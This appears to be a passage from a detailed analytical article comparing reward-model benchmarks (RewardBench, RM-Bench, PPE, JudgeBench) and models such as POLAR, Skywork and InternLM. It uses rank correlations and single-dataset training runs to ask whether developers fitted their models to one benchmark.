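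The model scores 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points more than versions trained only to choose correctly. The Qwen team calls both results state of the art, but V2's 8B Llama model had already scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, and the 40M variant had scored 83.4 on JudgeBench. The Qwen model does outscore some other generative models, such as the Nvidia model for which *RLBFF* reports 86.2 on RM-Bench.

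### How POLAR scores an answer

POLAR, like InternLM, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) describes a reward model that takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores how close the candidate is to the reference. The model has 1.8B and 7B versions.

The first stage of POLAR's training needs no human labels. One language model generates two continuations of the same text, and a different model generates a third. POLAR takes one of the first model's continuations as the reference and learns to score the other above the second model's. The team used 184 language models and training checkpoints to generate 3.6 trillion tokens of this text for the 7B version. This stage took about a week on 912 GPUs.

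The second stage taught POLAR which differences people care about. Annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

One of the paper's examples asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", with a one-sentence reference giving the right number, three:

| Candidate answer | POLAR-7B score |
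|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Right number, reworded | −1.34 |
| Right number, after spelling out the word | −6.48 |
| Wrong number, otherwise identical to the reference | −9.52 |

Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, even though the wrong one differs from the reference by a single digit. But the right answer that shows its working loses seven points for looking different from the reference, which is more than twice its lead over the wrong answer. POLAR therefore rewards resemblance to the reference as well as correctness.

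### Why POLAR is missing from the leaderboards

POLAR needs a reference answer, which RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench don't supply. On JudgeBench, two answers to an exam question might choose options K and C. If K is correct, a reference that reaches K would reveal the solution, and POLAR would only have to match the answers against it. The same is true of PPE's correctness half.

Another language model could write the references, which would avoid this, but the score would then depend on how many questions that model could solve. GPT-4o solved only 54.6% of JudgeBench's problems. The prompts behind PPE's human votes often have no right answer, so a reference would mostly reflect one writer's taste.

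Nobody appears to have published POLAR scores on any of the four benchmarks. POLAR is hard to test on them because it needs a reference answer, not because it was trained without labels. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, for example, describes a reward model that learns from how web documents continue, and reports gains on both versions of RewardBench.

### POLAR's own test on RMB

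Dou and colleagues instead adapted RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions on everyday tasks and safety. They used the top-ranked answer to each question as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-ranked answer above the third. They tested rival models twice, without and with the reference in the prompt, and kept the better result.

POLAR-7B beat WorldPM's UltraFeedback version by 5.8 points on average, with about a tenth of the parameters. The paper's other results show where that lead came from:

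| Model | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | 76.3 | – |
| Same 7B backbone and human labels, no POLAR pre-training | 76.5 | 70.8 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0 | – |
| Same 1.8B backbone and human labels, no POLAR pre-training | 72.6 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 65.5 | – |

The comparison is not a fair test of judgement. An ordinary 7B reward model trained on POLAR's human labels scored 70.8 without a reference and 76.5 with one, slightly more than POLAR. The reference added 5.7 points, almost exactly POLAR's lead over WorldPM, and POLAR's pre-training added nothing measurable at this size.

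Giving the rival models the reference didn't make up for this. They had not been trained to use one, and it lowered the scores of both Skywork's and InternLM's models. POLAR had been trained on exactly this task, ranking second above third.

Embeddings, which measure only how similar two texts are, nearly matched InternLM's 20B model overall, which shows how much the reference helps. On science and technical questions, embeddings scored 72.9, while neither Skywork's 27B model nor InternLM's 20B model scored above 61. POLAR-7B's 81.0 in that category is one of the paper's main results, but similarity to the reference was enough to achieve much of the gain.

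WorldPM may not have been the strongest rival either. If the 5.8 points refer to the same average as the table, WorldPM scored about 70.5, below Skywork's 27B model, and POLAR's lead over Skywork would be 3.9 points. That average weights the categories unequally. With all 12 weighted equally, POLAR-7B leads Skywork's 27B model by about eight points.

The paper also overstates how little labelled data POLAR needs. It says Skywork's 8B model used 40 million labelled examples, which is the size of V2's pool. But the Skywork models the team tested used about 80,000 pairs, roughly half of POLAR's 150,000 examples.

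The result is still useful to a developer who has good reference answers, since it shows that a small model can learn to use them. It provides little evidence about whether POLAR would outrank WorldPM or Skywork where no reference exists.

### Training four language models

For the reinforcement learning runs, Dou and colleagues used PPO and prompts with reference answers by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models. The table shows each trained model's average on 20 benchmarks:

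| Reward model used for training | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM-72B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
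| POLAR-1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Skywork's 27B reward model beats InternLM's 20B on all four language models, by only 0.3 points on InternLM3 but by 1.4 to 1.7 on the others. Skywork's 8B also beats InternLM's 7B on all four. The team that compared them came from InternLM's own laboratory, so it had no obvious reason to favour Skywork.

This order matches the two RewardBenches but contradicts RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE, where InternLM's 20B ranked higher. It also seems to contradict the Berkeley experiment, in which InternLM's 7B improved Llama 3.1 8B and Skywork's models did not. But that experiment measured only how much people liked the chatbot's answers, and on the POLAR team's general chat tests, both InternLM reward models also did slightly better than Skywork's with Llama.

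Skywork's advantage with Llama came from smaller drops in other scores. Training with InternLM's 20B lowered Llama's coding score from 70.7 to 58.6, while training with Skywork's 27B lowered it to 66.3. That is surprising, since InternLM's model had judged code more accurately on PPE.

POLAR's two sizes are 2.3 points apart on RMB. When they are used to train language models, the gap is 3.6 points with Llama, 1.9 with the larger Qwen model, and about half a point with the other two. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that preference tests miss something important. *R-Align* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two generative reward models had similar scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE votes, but a language model trained with one of them collapsed while its reward kept rising.

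The ablations support that view. On RMB, pre-training had made no difference to the 7B model. In reinforcement learning with InternLM3, it did:

| 7B reward model | InternLM3 8B after training |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| POLAR's human labels only | 59.7 |
| Human labels and references | 60.8 |
| Human labels, references and pre-training (POLAR-7B) | 63.2 |

The reference answers gave POLAR an advantage here too, because stronger language models had written them. But ordinary fine-tuning on those answers left InternLM3 and the smaller Qwen model about where they started and raised the larger Qwen model by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.0 for POLAR-7B.

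The human labels also helped, since the plain 7B reward model in the second row beats Skywork's 27B. The 7B model's training prompts came mainly from the same public collections as the prompts in the reinforcement learning runs, although the team removed exact overlaps. WorldPM's UltraFeedback version had a similar advantage over Skywork's and InternLM's models, so its lead over them may come partly from training on prompts similar to the test prompts.

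POLAR's gains also depend on which tests go into the average. AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard, three of the 20 benchmarks, account for 5.3 points of its nine-point gain with Llama. All three use language models as graders, and POLAR had steered Llama towards answers by GPT-4o and other models, which such graders tend to rate highly. The gains on mathematics and knowledge were smaller, at 4.6 and 2.3 points.

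## What the changes of rank show about fitting to one benchmark

WorldPM and POLAR have no comparable scores on most of the newer tests, so the best evidence about fitting to RewardBench is still Skywork's comparison of 24 earlier reward models. Skywork's and InternLM's first-generation models rose in rank on some of the newer tests and fell on others, as did most of the other models. One model's drop in rank proves little unless it is compared with the ranks of all 24. Across those models, the order on the original RewardBench predicts the order on RewardBench 2 well but predicts the orders on the other tests poorly.

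| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1 |
| LDL-Reward 27B | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| QRM-Gemma 27B | 3 | 1= | 23 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| **Skywork 27B v0.2** | 4 | 5 | 17 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Nemotron-70B | 5 | 1= | 4 | 1= | 4 | 3 |
| **Skywork 27B v0.1** | 6 | 4 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 4 |
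| QRM-Llama 8B | 7= | 10= | 2 | 15= | 11= | 8= |
| QRM-Llama 8B v2 | 7= | 10= | 3 | 23 | 14= | 15 |
| **Skywork 8B v0.2** | 7= | 9 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| URM 8B | 10 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 7 |
| **Skywork 8B v0.1** | 11 | 7 | 7 | 9= | 14= | 18 |
| GRM-Llama3 8B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9= | 17= | 16 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 13 | 13 | 14 | 15= | 10 | 20 |
| **InternLM2 20B** | 14 | 21 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| OffsetBias-RM 8B | 15 | 14 | 8 | 21 | 2 | 11= |
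| GRM-gemma2 2B | 16 | 16 | 21= | 19 | 19 | 11= |
| **InternLM2 7B** | 17 | 22 | 18= | 9= | 17= | 21 |
| GRM-Llama3 8B distill | 18 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| FsfairX 8B | 19 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| BTRM-Qwen2 7B | 20 | 20 | 13 | 12= | 20 | 8= |
| Eurus 7B | 21 | 19 | 15 | 20 | 11= | 23 |
| **InternLM2 1.8B** | 22 | 24 | 21= | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 23 | 17 | 20 | 12= | 22 | 17 |
| Starling-34B | 24 | 23 | 18= | 6 | 21 | 8= |

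### How well the old order predicts the new ones

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two orders of the same models agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Tied models each get the average of the places they occupy. With 24 models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 24 × 575 = 13,800. The squared differences in rank between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 add up to 241, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 241) / 13,800 = 0.90. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves 20 places counts as much as 100 models that move two places each.

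| Correlation with the RewardBench order | 24 models | Without QRM-Gemma | 39 single-dataset runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| JudgeBench | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| PPE correctness | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RM-Bench | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| PPE votes | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The last two columns are for checks that come later in this section.

These figures are rough because they come from only 24 models. A correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.7, and a correlation of 0.90 has one of about 0.8 to 0.95. The correlation for RewardBench 2 is therefore clearly different from those for the other four tests, but the differences among those four could be due to chance. Many of the models are also related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

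The RM-Bench correlation is especially unreliable because Skywork's printed score for its 8B v0.2 model is probably wrong. Replacing that score with the 72.1 from the notes with V2's code raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.45. Leaving out QRM-Gemma as well raises it to 0.62.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork calculated their own correlations between the benchmarks using Pearson's measure, which compares scores instead of ranks. Zhilin Wang noted the low correlation between PPE votes and RewardBench 2 in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. For that pair, the rank correlation across the 24 models is 0.15, or 0.30 without QRM-Gemma. Liu and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge a reward model by a single benchmark.

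The four newer tests (RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE) do not agree with each other much better than they agree with the original RewardBench. If developers had fitted their models mainly to RewardBench, the gap should be much larger. The six pairwise correlations among the newer tests range from 0.20 to 0.60 and average 0.45, while their correlations with RewardBench average 0.36. Without QRM-Gemma, the comparison reverses, with an average of 0.38 among the newer tests and 0.50 between them and RewardBench.

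RewardBench 2 predicts results on those four tests no better than its predecessor does. Its average correlation with them is 0.29, or 0.45 without QRM-Gemma, even though most of its prompts were unpublished. So two tests can correlate this weakly even when developers could not have trained on the questions in one of them.

### INF-ORM and QRM-Gemma

Two models derived from Skywork's work had very different results. INF Technology, a company in Shanghai, trained one of them, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, on Skywork's data. It is in the top three on all six tests in the table and second on RMB, the benchmark of everyday tasks. If Skywork's data were useful only for RewardBench, INF-ORM should have fallen in rank on the other tests.

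Its size probably helped a lot, though. The only other model with 70 billion parameters in the comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, is also the only other model in the top five on all six tests. A large backbone may make up for gaps in the training data. Separating the effect of size from that of the data would require training a small and a large version of one backbone on the same pairs, then comparing their changes of rank.

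QRM-Gemma-2-27B, by Nicolai Dorka, uses the same base model as Skywork's 27B but is trained to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. It ties for first on RewardBench 2 but is last or next to last on the other four newer tests, and it is also last on RMB. It does little better than guessing on PPE's human votes.

QRM-Gemma seems to have done more than fit to the first RewardBench, although its change of rank at first looks like an extreme case of such fitting. It scores 78.5 on the Factuality questions of RewardBench 2, slightly more than either of Skywork's 27B models. Those questions use unpublished prompts, so a model that had merely learned the first RewardBench should not do so well on them.

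A fault in Skywork's test runs is more likely, because all the bad results come from Skywork, while the Allen Institute's figures support both of the good ones. Malik and colleagues list the same 76.7 on RewardBench 2, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists QRM-Gemma third on the official RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025. The scores of Dorka's two smaller models, built on Llama, did not drop in the same way. Those models took second and third place on RM-Bench, although one of them did poorly on human votes.

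*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also provides some indirect evidence. It measures how much preference information a reward model's internal representations contain. On its harder test, QRM-Gemma scored 63.4, compared with 67.7 for Skywork's 27B v0.2 and 42.7 for plain Gemma 2 27B. QRM-Gemma's representations therefore seem sound, but the final scoring step could still be at fault.

QRM-Gemma scores 65.9 on RM-Bench, only 1.7 points below Skywork's 27B v0.2. A fault in the setup explains this result less well, because a badly broken setup should have pushed the score closer to 50. Nobody seems to have published a rerun, so the correlations without QRM-Gemma are safer to use for now.

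A third model, LDL-Reward, also uses a modified training method on a Gemma 27B backbone. It beats Skywork's 27B v0.2 by 0.7 points on RewardBench and 3.4 on RM-Bench, but loses by 2.8 on RewardBench 2 and 2.3 on JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues found that none of the modified Gemma 27B models beat Skywork's original on average.

### Four reasons for losing a rank

A model can lead on one benchmark and fall on another for at least four reasons, and each should leave a different pattern:

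| Reason | Expected pattern | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | High scores on the old questions, lower scores on new questions of the same kind | Retraining without the suspect pairs, or rewording the questions |
| Choosing data by its effect on the score | Gains on that benchmark and similar ones, little or none elsewhere | Training one backbone on data chosen with different benchmarks |
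| Chance in picking a leader | Small losses among models with nearly equal scores | A fresh sample of the same kind of question |
| Benchmarks that measure different things | Disagreement among the newer tests, and changes of rank even for models that nobody tuned to a benchmark | Testing many such models on all the benchmarks |

Contamination is the weakest explanation for the first generation's changes of rank. Skywork's models kept their places on RewardBench 2, and removing most of the overlapping prompts had not lowered their RewardBench scores. InternLM's models fell on RewardBench 2, but their older backbone explains this at least as well as contamination does.

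Chance matters most on JudgeBench, whose ranking is so noisy that even a perfect measure of quality could not correlate very highly with it. Sampling error is small on PPE votes, so chance explains very little of their weak correlation with RewardBench.

Chance and differences between tests also make any group of leaders look worse on a second test, so some of the fall in Skywork's ranks is to be expected. Its four models have an average place of 7.25 on RewardBench and 11.6 across RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE. The average place among 24 models is 12.5, so Skywork's models start 5.25 places above average. With a typical correlation of 0.36, they should keep about 0.36 × 5.25 = 1.9 places of that lead and average around 10.6 on the other tests.

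Skywork's models therefore fell about one place further than expected for models that started so high, and correcting the suspect RM-Bench score removes that difference. This does not rule out that Skywork fitted its models to RewardBench, because many of the other leading models used Skywork's models or data and may share the same weakness.

### Training on one dataset at a time

The best evidence on data selection comes from an appendix to the V2 paper. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, using the same method every time, and scored all of them on the same seven benchmarks. Differences between the results should therefore come mostly from the data. The table shows four of these runs, with Skywork's first 8B model for comparison:

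| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (Llama 3.1 Pro) | 87.7 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| 700,000-pair mixture | 85.6 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Arena votes (100,000) | 74.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| UltraInteract | 81.3 | 47.4 | 69.8 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| *Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1* | 92.5 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

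Different datasets give the best results on different tests. The Arena votes rank first of the 39 datasets on PPE votes but 32nd on RewardBench. UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, ranks first on PPE correctness but 34th on RewardBench 2.

Some of the Arena result may be due to contamination, because the training and test votes come from the same website and could overlap. Even without overlap, a model trained on Arena visitors' choices should be good at predicting more of them.

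Three Magpie datasets rank second to fourth on RewardBench, with scores of 87.4 to 87.8. On RewardBench 2, they score 58.7 to 60.2 and drop to between 17th and 20th. Infinity-Preference, the top dataset on RewardBench, drops to 16th.

The four datasets that do best on RewardBench average 59.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.2 for the four that do best on RewardBench 2 itself. A little of that gap will be luck, but a team that chose its data by RewardBench score alone could easily end up five or six points lower on RewardBench 2.

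Magpie data made up nearly three quarters of Skywork's first training set, yet Skywork's 8B v0.1 scored higher than the Magpie run in the table, by 4.8 points on RewardBench and by 13.4 on RewardBench 2, where it reached 73.1. Skywork's filtering and other data must have added something that Magpie lacks. The two models' scores differ by less than half a point on both halves of PPE and on RM-Bench, and Skywork's is 1.3 points lower on JudgeBench.

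Skywork's model scores 6.9 points higher on RewardBench and 9.1 higher on RewardBench 2 than the model trained on the 700,000-pair mixture, but slightly lower on all four other tests. We would expect this pattern if a team chose its data by RewardBench score. The gain extends to new questions of a similar kind, so it reflects a real but narrow skill.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Liu and colleagues do not name the backbone for the single-dataset runs, and Skywork trained its first model with different settings. The backbone was probably similar, because Skywork's first paper reported a RewardBench score of 86.9 for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the 700,000-pair mixture, close to the 85.6 here. The comparison is also consistent with Malik and colleagues' controlled runs, in which Skywork's data helped on both RewardBenches but not on RM-Bench or PPE.

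The 39 runs also test whether benchmarks disagree when nobody has picked the models for their scores. PPE votes again have the weakest correlation with RewardBench, 0.26, and PPE correctness has only 0.31 (last column of the earlier table). Some of the datasets' makers may have looked at RewardBench, but many datasets serve a single purpose, such as code or safety. A large part of the disagreement between RewardBench and PPE therefore seems to come from differences in what they measure.

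### "Metric capture"

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less for other teams' reward models than for their own. They read this as "a potential of metric capture to version 1", meaning that developers may have tuned their models to the first version until its scores stopped reflecting general quality.

That is compatible with the rank correlation of 0.90, because a correlation can be high and still be lower than another one. The Pearson correlation between the two versions is 0.97 for 17 of the institute's own models and 0.87 for the 24 models in Skywork's comparison. Metric capture is one possible explanation for this gap, but not the only one.

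The institute's 17 models are much more alike than the 24. They use closely related Llama backbones and only two sources of training data, so a change that helps on one test usually helps on the others. Three are deliberately bad models, whose very low scores widen the range of scores and raise any Pearson correlation. Among these 17, even PPE votes correlate with RewardBench at 0.94, compared with a rank correlation of 0.16 among the 24.

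The single-dataset runs also count against the metric-capture explanation. Their rank correlation between the two versions is only 0.58, lower than for the released models, even though Liu and colleagues did not pick those datasets for high RewardBench scores. This suggests that varying the type of data is enough to weaken the correlation.

Metric capture also implies that the models tuned most closely to the first RewardBench should score lower on RewardBench 2 than their old scores predict. A straight line fitted to the 24 pairs of scores predicts 74.0 on RewardBench 2 for Skywork's 27B v0.2, which scores 75.3. All four Skywork models are on or above the line, by 1.7 points on average. The three InternLM models are 8 to 12 points below it and RM-Mistral is about 11 above it, so these four weaken the correlation far more than Skywork's models do.

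This is only weak evidence in Skywork's favour, because the two versions share some kinds of question. A developer could fit a model to both without any visible drop from one to the next. RM-Bench and PPE, where Skywork's data brought no clear gain, are better tests for such fitting.

### Do other models change places as much?

Models from outside China change rank just as much. On RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE, the seven first-generation Skywork and InternLM models move an average of 4.8 places from their RewardBench ranks. The other 17 models move 6.2 places, or 5.3 without QRM-Gemma. Starling-34B, from Berkeley, rises from last on RewardBench to 6th on PPE votes. OffsetBias-RM, from the South Korean company NCSOFT, rises from 15th to 2nd on PPE correctness but falls to 21st on votes.

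A larger study of general-purpose language models finds a similar split between human preferences and correct answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models from nine companies judge pairs of answers on RewardBench, JudgeBench and MT-Bench, an older test labelled with human experts' preferences. They measured agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

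When the judges are ranked by kappa, their ranks on RewardBench and JudgeBench have a correlation of 0.89, but their ranks on MT-Bench have a correlation of only 0.51 with those on either of the other two. Llama 3.3 70B is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. These judges are ordinary language models that were not trained to top a reward-model leaderboard, so tests of preference and tests of correctness evidently rank judges differently even without such training.

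The judges' correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench and JudgeBench is much higher than the 0.47 for the 24 reward models. This could mean that the reward models' RewardBench scores reflect some fitting to that benchmark. But the judges also differ far more in ability, with JudgeBench accuracies from 64.5% to 96.4%, compared with 57.5% to 70.2% for the reward models. A test with 350 pairs can rank the judges fairly well but can hardly rank the reward models at all.

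Five of the 21 judges are Chinese, and none moves more than five places between RewardBench and JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rises from 10th to 5th, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 8B also rise. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each fall one or two places. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 falls the most, from 2nd to 8th.

Two Chinese models and an American one all scored low on *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a newer test of instruction following. V2's 8B Llama model scored 0.133, and InternLM's 20B model scored 0.040. The Allen Institute's 70B reward model, which V2 had led by eight points on RewardBench 2, scored 0.124.

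*Reward Auditor* (2025) suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the weaknesses found in a model as well as its rank. It looks for weaknesses in reward models by altering the test material, and compares the results for the same models on two benchmarks. InternLM's 20B and FsfairX showed many weaknesses on both, but for some other models the weaknesses found differed between the two.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that any single ranking also depends on how the benchmark's makers average its categories, as happened with InternLM's scores on RM-Bench. The paper criticises RewardBench 2 and similar tests for mainly checking which answer scores highest, because a reward model can pass such a test even if the sizes of its scores are misleading.

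Researchers have not yet shown which benchmark's ranking best predicts how reward models perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compares its own ranking of the models with their results in practice. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival tests. But all of these values could come from comparing just six models, and with so few models a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.9 to be unlikely to arise by chance.
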